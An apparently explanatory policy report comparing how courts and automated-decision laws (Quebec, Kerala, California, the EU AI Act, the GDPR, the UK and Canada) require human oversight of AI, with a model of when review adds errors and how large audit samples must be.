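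UNESCO's version of scaling is a principle of proportionality. In *UNESCO Just Drew the Red Lines for AI in Courts*, Saad explains that this means limiting AI to what is necessary and adjusting its use to the gravity of the legal impact. Scheduling is generally acceptable, while influence on sentencing or core findings of fact often is not. Saad treats any system that recommends outcomes or weighs evidence as unacceptable, even if a judge signs the result. Marval's summary is milder and mentions only "decisive influence" over decisions. The difference matters a great deal for drafting tools, which recommend an outcome in nearly every draft without necessarily having a decisive influence on the decision.

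### Tasks that stay with the judge

Quebec's courts limit judges' use of generative AI according to the task. The chief judges of the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts signed joint guidelines on 31 August 2026. Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* advise judges not to use generative AI for substantive legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence and credibility, deciding the outcome or writing any part of the reasons. A stronger clause states that a judge "must not" use AI if the purpose or effect of using it is to determine the legal outcome, interpret contested facts or formulate reasons.

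The force of that clause is uncertain. The guidelines contain no sanctions, and both they and the courts' announcement, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), describe them as recommendations, so "strongly discourages" is probably a fairer description than "bans".

The chief judges give two main reasons. The first is that judging is a human act involving deliberation, context, dignity and moral responsibility, whereas AI has no conscience and is accountable to nobody. Better software would not remove this objection. The second, more temporary reason is that the courts have no authorised, secure tools of their own. The guidelines are open to periodic review, partly to take account of such tools if they become available. The Superior Court of Quebec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework*, a separate document for a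 pilot project, likewise limits AI to supporting judges and excludes automating legal reasoning.

Under strict conditions, a judge may still consider using AI to translate or correct the judge's own text (but not a draft judgment), build a chronology from facts the judge has already identified, find information in a specified document, or summarise testimony in a purely descriptive way. The judge must independently verify all output against the judge's notes, the recording, the transcript or another original source. If in doubt, the judge should abstain from using AI. According to the guidelines, this checking can cancel out the gain in efficiency.

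An AI tool may help report what a witness said and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. This limit depends on distinguishing descriptive from normative selection, which works well for a chronology. It works less well for a summary, because shortening two hours of testimony to a page means leaving things out, and choosing what to leave out is already a judgment about relevance. Fully checking the summary against the source could catch the omissions, but the selection would still be normative.

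If AI is kept away from a task, nobody has to catch its errors there. But this approach depends on judges complying, which is hard for outsiders to check because the guidelines don't require judges to log or disclose their use of AI.

The most direct protection against automation bias is an optional questionnaire in the annex. Judges consider whether they analysed the matter themselves before consulting the tool, whether they avoided using its text as a starting point for their reasons, and whether they kept a record of their earlier thinking. If not, they should abstain. The questionnaire therefore addresses the order in which judges do their own analysis and consult the tool, which most of the rules leave open. But the courts state that it has no normative value and that a judge may adapt or ignore it.

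India's Kerala High Court set stricter rules in its July 2025 policy for the state's district courts. Judges and staff there may never use AI to reach findings, grant relief or write orders and judgments. They may use approved AI tools for other work under human supervision, and a translator or judge must verify AI translations. The court cited concerns including privacy, data security and the erosion of trust in judicial decisions. Violations can lead to disciplinary action.

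The Kerala policy also requires courts to keep an audit record of every use, including the tool and the human verification that followed, which Brazil's log need not show. This record gives auditors a starting point, but they could not use it to calculate the share of errors that checks catch, because a description of a check need not list the errors it found or missed.

### The judge's personal responsibility

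England and Wales leave more to the individual judge. Under their guidance for judicial office holders, first issued in December 2023 and revised since, judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name and should check AI output before relying on it. The guidance lists summarising text and administrative work as potentially useful applications. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for research into new information that the judge cannot verify independently, because public chatbots do not provide reliable research or convincing legal reasoning.

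Judges in England and Wales generally do not have to disclose AI use, because they do not ordinarily have to describe how they prepared a judgment. This treats AI much like a judge's own notes or a clerk's memo. The comparison is reasonable when a tool reminds a judge of a familiar rule, but weaker when the judge cannot easily notice what the tool has left out. Parties who do not know about the tool cannot help look for those omissions. CEPEJ's guidelines, by contrast, give parties the right to know which elements of a decision AI assisted.

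Such guidance reflects a wider concern about public trust. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, who reported judges' fears that AI could introduce errors and biases, expose private data or undermine the right to a trial by a human judge.

California sets stricter duties for court work outside judging than for deciding cases. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) required any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must require court staff, and judges acting outside their adjudicative role, to take reasonable steps to verify output and correct errors, and to label any work for the public that consists entirely of AI output. Under a separate standard, judges deciding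 cases "should" take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material, including any that others prepare for them, and "should consider" whether to disclose AI use.

This reverses the NCSC's scale by placing the weakest duty on the use with the highest impact. A court leaflet written wholly by AI needs a label, but a judge only has to consider whether to mention AI in a ruling that could take away someone's house. Respect for judicial independence may explain the difference. It matters in practice because most of the state's 58 superior courts have decided to allow generative AI, as *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (Sawicki, 2026) reported in March.

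An earlier version of California's Senate Bill 574 would have required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) attributes concern about the bill's subject to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on AI errors. It also warns that even with human oversight, AI can miss key information that a traditional review would find. At the time, the Los Angeles County Superior Court was testing an AI clerk for judges, and at least nine other states had active pilots.

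In the summer of 2026, lawmakers agreed to replace the disclosure duty with a review of the judges' standard every two years, but the final version dropped the two-year interval as well. The governor signed the bill on 30 September. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), only requires the Judicial Council to revisit the standard publicly and revise it as necessary. Lawyers and arbitrators face firmer rules. Lawyers must disclose generative AI use for every document they submit to a court and personally verify every citation in their filings. Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI.

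An older American ruling relies on warnings. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the sentence of Eric Loomis, whose pre-sentence report included high scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. Loomis argued that their use violated due process, partly because the developer kept the method secret. The court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score may not be the determining factor, and the judge must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence.

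The court also required every pre-sentence report containing a COMPAS score to warn the judge about the tool's limits:

- The developer's trade secrets prevent disclosure of how the tool weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
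- Operators must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.
- The developer designed COMPAS for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court reasoned that a score describes a group of similar people, but a defendant is entitled to an individual sentence, and that an informed judge can give the score suitable weight. Because the warning is the same in every case, it gives a judge grounds for general caution but does not help the judge recognise which scores are wrong or how far to discount them. A judge could respond by distrusting every score equally, which would raise the false override rate along with the catch rate. The duty to give independent reasons is more demanding, though a judge can write such reasons after the score has shaped the decision.

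In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT. The judge, in Cartagena, had consulted it in a case about a health insurer's duties towards a child with autism and included its answers in the judgment. The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting ChatGPT, so AI had not replaced the judge's reasoning.

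The court still used the case to set out principles for other judges, including transparency, verification, human control and continuous monitoring. Judges who use AI should say where and how they used it. The court also ordered the judiciary's governing council to produce guidelines, which the council issued in December 2024. The ruling offers a useful test for drafting tools, but it is hard to enforce. Unless a judge keeps a dated record, the only evidence of whether the judge or the AI decided first may be the judge's own account.

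China's Supreme People's Court has combined an expansive programme of court AI with personal responsibility for judges. Its 2022 opinion on judicial AI states that the technology may only assist judges and never decide in their place, however far it advances. To keep judicial power and accountability with the people who try cases, the opinion treats AI results as a reference and gives the judge final responsibility. It also lets users decline AI help or stop using it at any time, a freedom that is difficult to reconcile with FaXin's alerts.

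### What counts as effective supervision

"Effective" has little precise meaning in these rules. CEPEJ uses the phrase "effective human oversight" without defining it, although its duty to review every output thoroughly gives some idea of the meaning. The TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium prefers "meaningful" review and comes closer to a definition by saying that a person in the loop engages with the output, checks it, revises it where necessary and makes the decision. California's standard is "reasonable steps". Quebec's guidelines are the most concrete because they identify the sources a judge must return to.

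All of these describe what the reviewer does, and none sets a required result, such as a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch. The consortium recommends evaluating tools for hallucinations against specific thresholds, but it sets no similar threshold for the people who check the tools' output. A judge who reads every draft and misses most of the errors could therefore comply with nearly all of the rules below.

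| Rule | What triggers stricter supervision | Who supervises | How often | What must be recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC consortium (US) | A higher risk tier, based mainly on legal rights | The user; court oversight committees | During use; checklist at 30 days, quarterly and yearly | Tasks and purposes of AI use |
| CEPEJ | A later phase; liberty, minors or fundamental rights | The judge; oversight committees and independent auditors | Every output; periodic audits | Any AI use in judicial decision-making |
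| UNESCO | Graver legal impact | The judge; judicial authorities | Periodic assessment of judges' use | No fixed log, but systems should be auditable |
| Quebec | Closeness to legal reasoning, which is off limits | The judge | Every output | Nothing required; the optional annex suggests a trace of prior analysis |
| Kerala (India) | Findings, relief and judgments are off limits | Judges, staff and translators | Every use | The tool and the verification |
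| California | Nothing for judging; firmer duties cover other court work | The judge or staff member | Every use | No log; a label on public work made entirely by AI, outside judging |
| England and Wales | No formal trigger; legal analysis is not recommended | The judge | Before relying on output | Nothing routinely |
| *Loomis* (Wisconsin) | A COMPAS score at sentencing | The sentencing judge | Every such sentence | Written warnings and independent reasons |
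| T-323 (Colombia) | Any risk that AI replaces the judge's reasoning | The judge; the judiciary's governing council issues guidelines | Every use, with continuous monitoring | Where and how the judge used AI |
| 2022 opinion (China) | No graded trigger in the principle that AI only assists | The judge | Every decision | Nothing under that principle |

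## Laws on human review of automated public decisions

Court rules on AI share much of their vocabulary, including "high risk" and "effective" oversight, with broader laws on automated decisions. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. European data protection law gives people rights against decisions in which no human took a real part. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets how much human involvement a federal department's decision needs. The European laws apply to courts, at least in part, but the Canadian directive does not.

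### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act divides most of its duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A court that licenses a drafting tool is a deployer, while one that builds its own is usually both provider and deployer.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended up to 27 July 2026). This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse would presumably include a judge signing drafts without reading them.

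The provider must enable the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. A judge would need to know, for example, that a drafting tool sometimes invents precedents.
2. Remain aware of automation bias. The article singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, which describes nearly every court tool.
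3. Interpret the output correctly. A judge who sees "moderate risk" would need to know roughly what probability the label stands for.
4. Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

The list covers both review of individual cases and supervision of the whole system. A judge can override a draft, but in most courts probably only an administrator could switch the tool off for everyone. The item on automation bias is the least demanding, since a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. A provider could arguably comply with it by putting a warning on the screen, similar to the one *Loomis* requires in Wisconsin.

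Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Brazil's clause on automation and impact is similar, but it allows courts to adjust their supervision rather than requiring them to. The provider can build the measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14 has no scale of autonomy, and it specifies a level of review for only one use, the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

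### What a court must do as deployer

Under Article 26, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As an example of what happens without training, the EDPS cites EPV-R, a tool that courts in the Basque Country have used since 2010 to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and sometimes followed its recommendations without critically evaluating them.

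The article does not define "support", which could include enough time to review each output. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a court could give a well-trained judge more drafts than anyone would have time to read.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. They must keep the system logs they control for at least six months. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires these logs to show what a reviewer changed.

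Under the AI Act, public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database, a rule similar to Brazil's duty to register tools on Sinapses. The Act also requires more disclosure than most of the court rules do. Deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, whereas judges in Brazil and in England and Wales generally do not have to disclose their use of AI.

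### Which court tools are high risk

Annex III to the AI Act lists the uses that count as high risk. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it would apply this to particular tools:

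| Court tool | Draft classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting judgments, even for small claims | High risk | It applies the law and is close to the decision |
| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of a case | High risk | It helps to apply the law to those facts |
| Recommending whether a case is admissible | High risk | It makes a substantive assessment |
| Sorting claims by area of law | Exempt | The task is narrow or preparatory |
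| Proofreading a judgment that a judge has written | Exempt | It improves finished human work |
| Checking a judge's draft for factual questions it missed | Exempt | The judge has already done the assessment |
| Searching case law by keyword | Not covered | It only retrieves information |
| Transcribing hearings | Not covered | It does not analyse what people said |
| Building a chronology from the evidence | Not covered | It organises material without evaluating it |

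The chronology entry in the Commission's draft is questionable because it treats compiling a chronology as a way of organising and finding material. Quebec's guidelines let judges use AI for a chronology only if they have already identified the facts, because choosing which events to include can shape how a judge sees the case. The draft is more careful about transcripts, noting that its conclusion could change if AI also summarised them or selected the key arguments.

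Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. A system that detects patterns must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. The European Commission takes this to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review. Providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify for an exemption, and market surveillance authorities supervise them.

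The Commission wants these exemptions read narrowly. Software that files documents into fixed folders performs a procedural task, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" does not, because the labels influence the person reading the documents. A tool that shows an official the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, while one that recommends an outcome is not. Providers also cannot gain an exemption by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. A program that groups similar claims could be exempt, but if it also finds earlier rulings and suggests text for the decision, the whole system is high risk.

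Brazil's annex closely resembles Article 6(3). Its low-risk entries also include procedural acts, detecting patterns, improving earlier human work and preparing for high-risk tasks. But Brazil classes drafting tools as low risk if the judge supervises and finalises the text. Under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot lower a system's risk class simply by requiring human involvement, since this doesn't change what the system is for. Rio de Janeiro's ASSIS, which drafts decisions from the case file, would almost certainly be high risk in the EU. The Commission has the better argument, because lowering the risk class on a promise of review also removes the audits that might show whether the review takes place.

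A system that profiles people, for instance by predicting their behaviour, can never use the AI Act's exemptions. This would seem to cover bail scores, but the Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. The European Commission notes that not all software for automated decisions meets this definition. A score like Kentucky's, which only adds up points for twelve answers, might fall outside the Act, even though it can affect whether someone goes to jail.

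### When the rules apply

European courts do not have to follow Articles 14 and 26 yet. The rules for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Garrigues, the omnibus was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The Annex III rules now apply from 2 December 2027. For older systems intended for public authorities, the European Commission gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

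Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an officially published "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management for AI providers. The others, which would have to cover human oversight, were still in development.

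Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's draft of May 2026 covers only classification, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. The Commission plans separate guidelines on complying with the requirements for high-risk systems. This guidance is not binding, since only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, already has a guideline on Article 14.

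### GDPR and the human who is there in name only

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. It expanded its predecessor's protections against automated decisions (Privacy Laws & Business, 2025). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

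Courts have to follow the GDPR too, but data protection authorities cannot supervise them when they act in their judicial capacity. Criminal justice falls under a separate directive with a similar rule on automated decisions.

Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 no longer applies once a human takes part in the decision, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who changes nothing. The EU's data protection authorities responded with guidelines, revised in 2018, that require human involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply an automatic profile without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Organisations should also record in their data protection impact assessment how much humans are involved and at what stage.

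The Dutch authority published more detailed guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. This is a demanding standard for an AI-drafted ruling, because the judge would have to return to the file to find what the draft omitted.

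### When the score is the decision

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some organisations that only produce scores. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. On a narrow reading of Article 22, SCHUFA had not made a decision, because it had supplied only the score and the bank had decided on the loan.

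The Court rejected this reading. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would escape Article 22, and the applicant would have to ask for an explanation from a bank that generally did not have one.

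The SCHUFA ruling could matter for courts that buy risk scores from outside suppliers. A score that judges follow in nearly every case closely resembles SCHUFA's, although the Court was writing about contracts and did not consider a judge with a legal duty to decide independently. It is less clear what the ruling adds when a court runs its own tool, because there is no second organisation that could escape responsibility. The issue is then whether the judge's involvement was meaningful.

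The "draws strongly" test measures reliance, not accuracy. Frequent agreement with the scores, as among the police who used VioGén, does not show whether anyone checked them. The test makes sense for a rule about who owes people an explanation, but it is less useful for finding out whether human review works.

### The UK's 2025 change

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The word "meaningful" has moved from guidance into the statute, but the Act does not define it. A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring whether certain kinds of involvement count as meaningful, and could use them to rule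 out rubber-stamping or to allow it.

The Act also relaxes the earlier general prohibition on solely automated decisions, according to the law firm Freshfields. Organisations can now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they inform those people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

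The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. A decision does not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes an *opportunity* for a human to accept, reject or influence it, even if that person never looks at it.

Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is updating its guidance. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ICO held in earlier guidance that meaningful human involvement should come after the automated decision and relate to the actual outcome. Burges Salmon points out that many large systems work by triage. If people see only the cases that the software flags, the others get no human review.

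Organisations may also misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. Chambers describes an ICO report based on conversations with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions and did not realise it.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's directive focuses on the impact of the decision. It covers any system, tool or statistical model that a federal department uses to make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. A simple points score would qualify. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so would a tool that only assists the officer making the final decision. Unlike organisations under Article 22, departments therefore cannot avoid the directive by adding a human to the process.

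Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment. This is a questionnaire whose score places the project at one of four levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page lists effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, and explains that the level also depends on how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The table gives the main requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

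| Level | Typical impact | Outside expert review | Staff training | Special approval | Human role in each decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | None | None | None required |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | At least one expert | Documentation | None | None required |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department | Set points for intervention; a human makes the final decision |
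| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board | As for level III |

From level II upwards, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. According to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the secretariat has since reviewed the directive again and planned to publish the result in late spring 2025, so some of these details may have changed.

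Suppose a department uses software to decide whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. If the benefit is a single $50 payment that the department can easily send later, the project might score at level I. The software can then refuse the claim without human review. The department must still test the system for bias before launch, monitor its outcomes and publish a general explanation of common results. It must also tell the claimant how to challenge the refusal.

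If the benefit is a monthly disability payment that covers the claimant's rent, the project would more likely reach level III. At that level, an outside expert reviews the system, staff take a course on it and the deputy head approves it. The claimant gets notice that the department uses automation, and an individual explanation if the department refuses the claim. An officer must make the final decision. An officer who has two minutes for the file, sees "not eligible" on the screen and clicks to confirm would apparently meet this requirement, because the directive does not specify how closely the officer must look.

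European law would treat the disability claim somewhat differently. Annex III of the AI Act also lists systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits, so the software would be high risk regardless of the officer's role. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the decision might still count as solely automated despite the two-minute confirmation, in which case the department would need a law that authorises it. The UK's stricter limits would also apply, because the claim involves health data.

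### What counts as a real human decision

The EDPS describes a Polish system that shows how the tests differ. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to override the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

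In Canada, having a human confirm each category would probably satisfy the wording of level III. Under the GDPR guidelines, an adviser whose manager forbids overrides has no authority to change the outcome, so those decisions were arguably automated. Under the AI Act, the employment service would be at fault as deployer because it failed to give advisers the necessary training, authority and support, but this would not make the advisers' decisions automated.

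| Law | When a person must take part | What makes the involvement real | Proof that reviewers catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whenever a high-risk system is in use | The five abilities in Article 14; competence, training, authority and support | Not expressly required |
| GDPR | If no exception allows automation; otherwise usually on request | Authority, competence, all relevant data and actual influence | Not required |
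| UK 2025 Act | On request for most automated decisions | "Meaningful" involvement, considering the extent of profiling | Not required |
| Canada's directive | At levels III and IV | Points for intervention and a human final decision | Not required |

Canada comes closest to requiring published results, since departments must publish information on how effectively and efficiently each system meets the programme's objectives. But a department could comply without measuring how many errors its officers catch.

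The best legal basis for requiring such evidence is probably the word "effectively" in Article 14. The EDPS defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. If the Court of Justice adopted a similar definition, a provider would have trouble showing compliance without some measure of the errors that overseers catch. But the EDPS does not offer its definition as legal interpretation, and Article 14 requires only that people *can* effectively oversee the system. A provider might demonstrate that by pointing to a clear interface and an override button.

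*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how regulators might check human oversight, from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations of whether it works. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a court trained its judges and that they can reject a tool's draft, but only an evaluation, such as one that plants errors in test files, would show how many errors the judges find. The unfinished harmonised standards may settle which approach providers take. If the oversight standard is a checklist, a drafting tool could be presumed compliant before anyone has measured how many errors judges catch.

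## Why oversight should vary with automation and impact

Most of the reasoning for varying oversight with automation and impact comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and predates courtroom AI. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) already covers both factors in Brazil's clause, automation and impact. It divides tasks into four stages that a machine can take over to varying degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It assesses a proposed degree of automation mainly by its effects on people, such as their workload, understanding of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. It then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

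Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes human work rather than simply replacing it. A judge who edits a machine's draft has to notice when an important fact from the file is missing, which is probably harder than finding the important facts while writing a ruling from scratch.

### Why people stop watching

People who check a tool that is nearly always right rarely find errors, so when they are busy they shift their attention to work that seems to need it more. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with monitoring. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. The review also found that automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. This is a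 problem for courts, because many of their rules consist of telling judges to check. A panel of three appeal judges also may not be much safer than a single judge.

A higher degree of automation also brings greater benefits when the machine works and greater problems when it fails, according to slides hosted by NASA. Experiments comparing degrees of automation mostly fit this pattern. Performance dropped most sharply after a failure where automation had moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In a court, that is roughly the step from labelling a defendant "moderate risk" to recommending release.

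Those experiments apply only loosely to courts, though. Most participants were students, and the automation often failed completely, forcing people to take over by hand. A drafting tool that invents a precedent keeps running and its output looks normal, which presumably makes the failure harder to notice. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more generally that experimental data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. The research supports the direction of the effect, but a court cannot use it to estimate how much attention its judges will lose when it moves from using AI for legal research to using it for drafting.

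The NASA slides propose transparency as a remedy, so that the operator can see what the machine is doing. However, Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites evidence that transparency made people worse at detecting and correcting a model's errors, and that explanations led them to trust wrong recommendations more. There is better evidence for occasionally handing the task back to the operator. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this as an established way to prevent complacency and reproduces the effect in a computer simulation. A court could do the same by giving judges every tenth case without the AI draft. This would lose some of the time saved, but it would show how unaided rulings compare with AI-assisted ones.

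### When review adds errors

Suppose a tool decides whether appeals arrived on time. There are only two possible answers, so changing a wrong output always makes it right and changing a right output always makes it wrong. With a machine error rate *e*, a catch rate *c* and a false override rate *f*, the share of wrong results after review is

error after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the error rate is simply *e*. Review therefore reduces errors only if

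*f* < *ce* / (1 − *e*)

A tool that errs 2 percent of the time would produce 200 wrong outputs in 10,000. A reviewer who catches half of them leaves 100. If the same reviewer wrongly changes 3 percent of the 9,800 correct outputs, that adds 294 errors, for a total of 394, almost twice as many as with no review. To break even, the reviewer could wrongly change only about 1 percent of the correct outputs.

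These figures count every error equally. If a missed machine error does five times as much harm as a wrong override, the same reviewer reduces total harm from 1,000 units (200 × 5) to 794 (100 × 5 + 294). The break-even false override rate rises to about 5 percent.

| Machine error rate | Break-even *f*, equal harm | Break-even *f*, missed error five times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 27.8% |
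| 2% | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

*All rows assume that the reviewer catches half of the machine's errors.*

The table shows that as a tool improves, its reviewer has to be more careful about changing its output, but the human-factors research suggests that the reviewer will pay less attention. Brazil's CNJ says that more automation calls for more human validation. For a very reliable tool, however, more validation of the same kind could easily make the results worse. It would be better to change the kind of supervision, for instance by sending people only the outputs most likely to be wrong.

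Suppose the tool can flag 1,000 of its 10,000 outputs as doubtful, and these contain 120 of the 200 errors. A reviewer with the same habits as before catches 60 of the 120 errors and wrongly changes about 26 of the 880 correct outputs. That leaves roughly 166 errors, compared with 394 when the reviewer checks every output. The drawback is that 80 of the remaining errors are in cases that nobody reviews.

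### What "impact" covers

The word "impact" combines two things that the model separates. One is the ratio between the harm of a missed error and the harm of a wrong override. The break-even rate depends only on this ratio, so doubling both harms does not change it. A wrong override can also do more harm than a missed error. If a tool correctly recommends release and the judge orders detention instead, the wrong override puts someone in jail. If that is five times as bad as missing one of the tool's errors, the break-even rate in the example falls to 0.2 percent. A rule that requires more review whenever liberty is at stake does not establish which mistake is worse.

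The other is the size of the harm, which determines how much of a judge's time review is worth. Suppose the reviewer improves and wrongly changes only 0.5 percent of correct outputs. Review now catches 100 errors and adds 49, for a net gain of 51. At ten minutes per output, this takes about 1,667 hours, or 33 hours per net error avoided. Spending that long is reasonable to prevent a wrongful detention but absurd to prevent a misrouted document. This is the best argument for scaling case-level review to impact, but it holds only once the reviewer prevents more harm than they cause.

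The model assumes two possible outcomes, but most rulings have more, and a judge who spots an error in a damages award may replace it with a different error. The model also treats the rates of caught errors and false overrides as fixed. Both tend to be higher when the reviewer is suspicious, and both probably vary with the difficulty of the case. The model also doesn't account for who bears the errors, so a tool could pass while performing badly for one group of defendants.

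It also compares review with letting the machine decide alone, which few courts would allow. For most courts, the practical alternative is a judge with no tool. If unaided judges got 5 percent of the same cases wrong, they would make 500 errors, while the tool with its clumsy reviewer would make 394. A court deciding whether to adopt a tool therefore also needs to know its judges' error rate without one.

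### How far a sample can reach

Under periodic supervision, an auditor who properly checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that the tool's error rate is below about 1 percent. A tool with a 1 percent error rate would produce 300 correct outputs in a row only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). With no errors in the sample, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 outputs. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent.

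How much a review reveals about the error rate depends on the number of outputs checked, not their share of the total. The EDPS checklist gives the example of reviewing 10 percent of decision logs. For a small court with 500 outputs a month, that means 50 checks, and even if none reveals an error, the error rate could still be almost 6 percent. For a national system with 100,000 outputs, it means 10,000 checks, which may be more than necessary.

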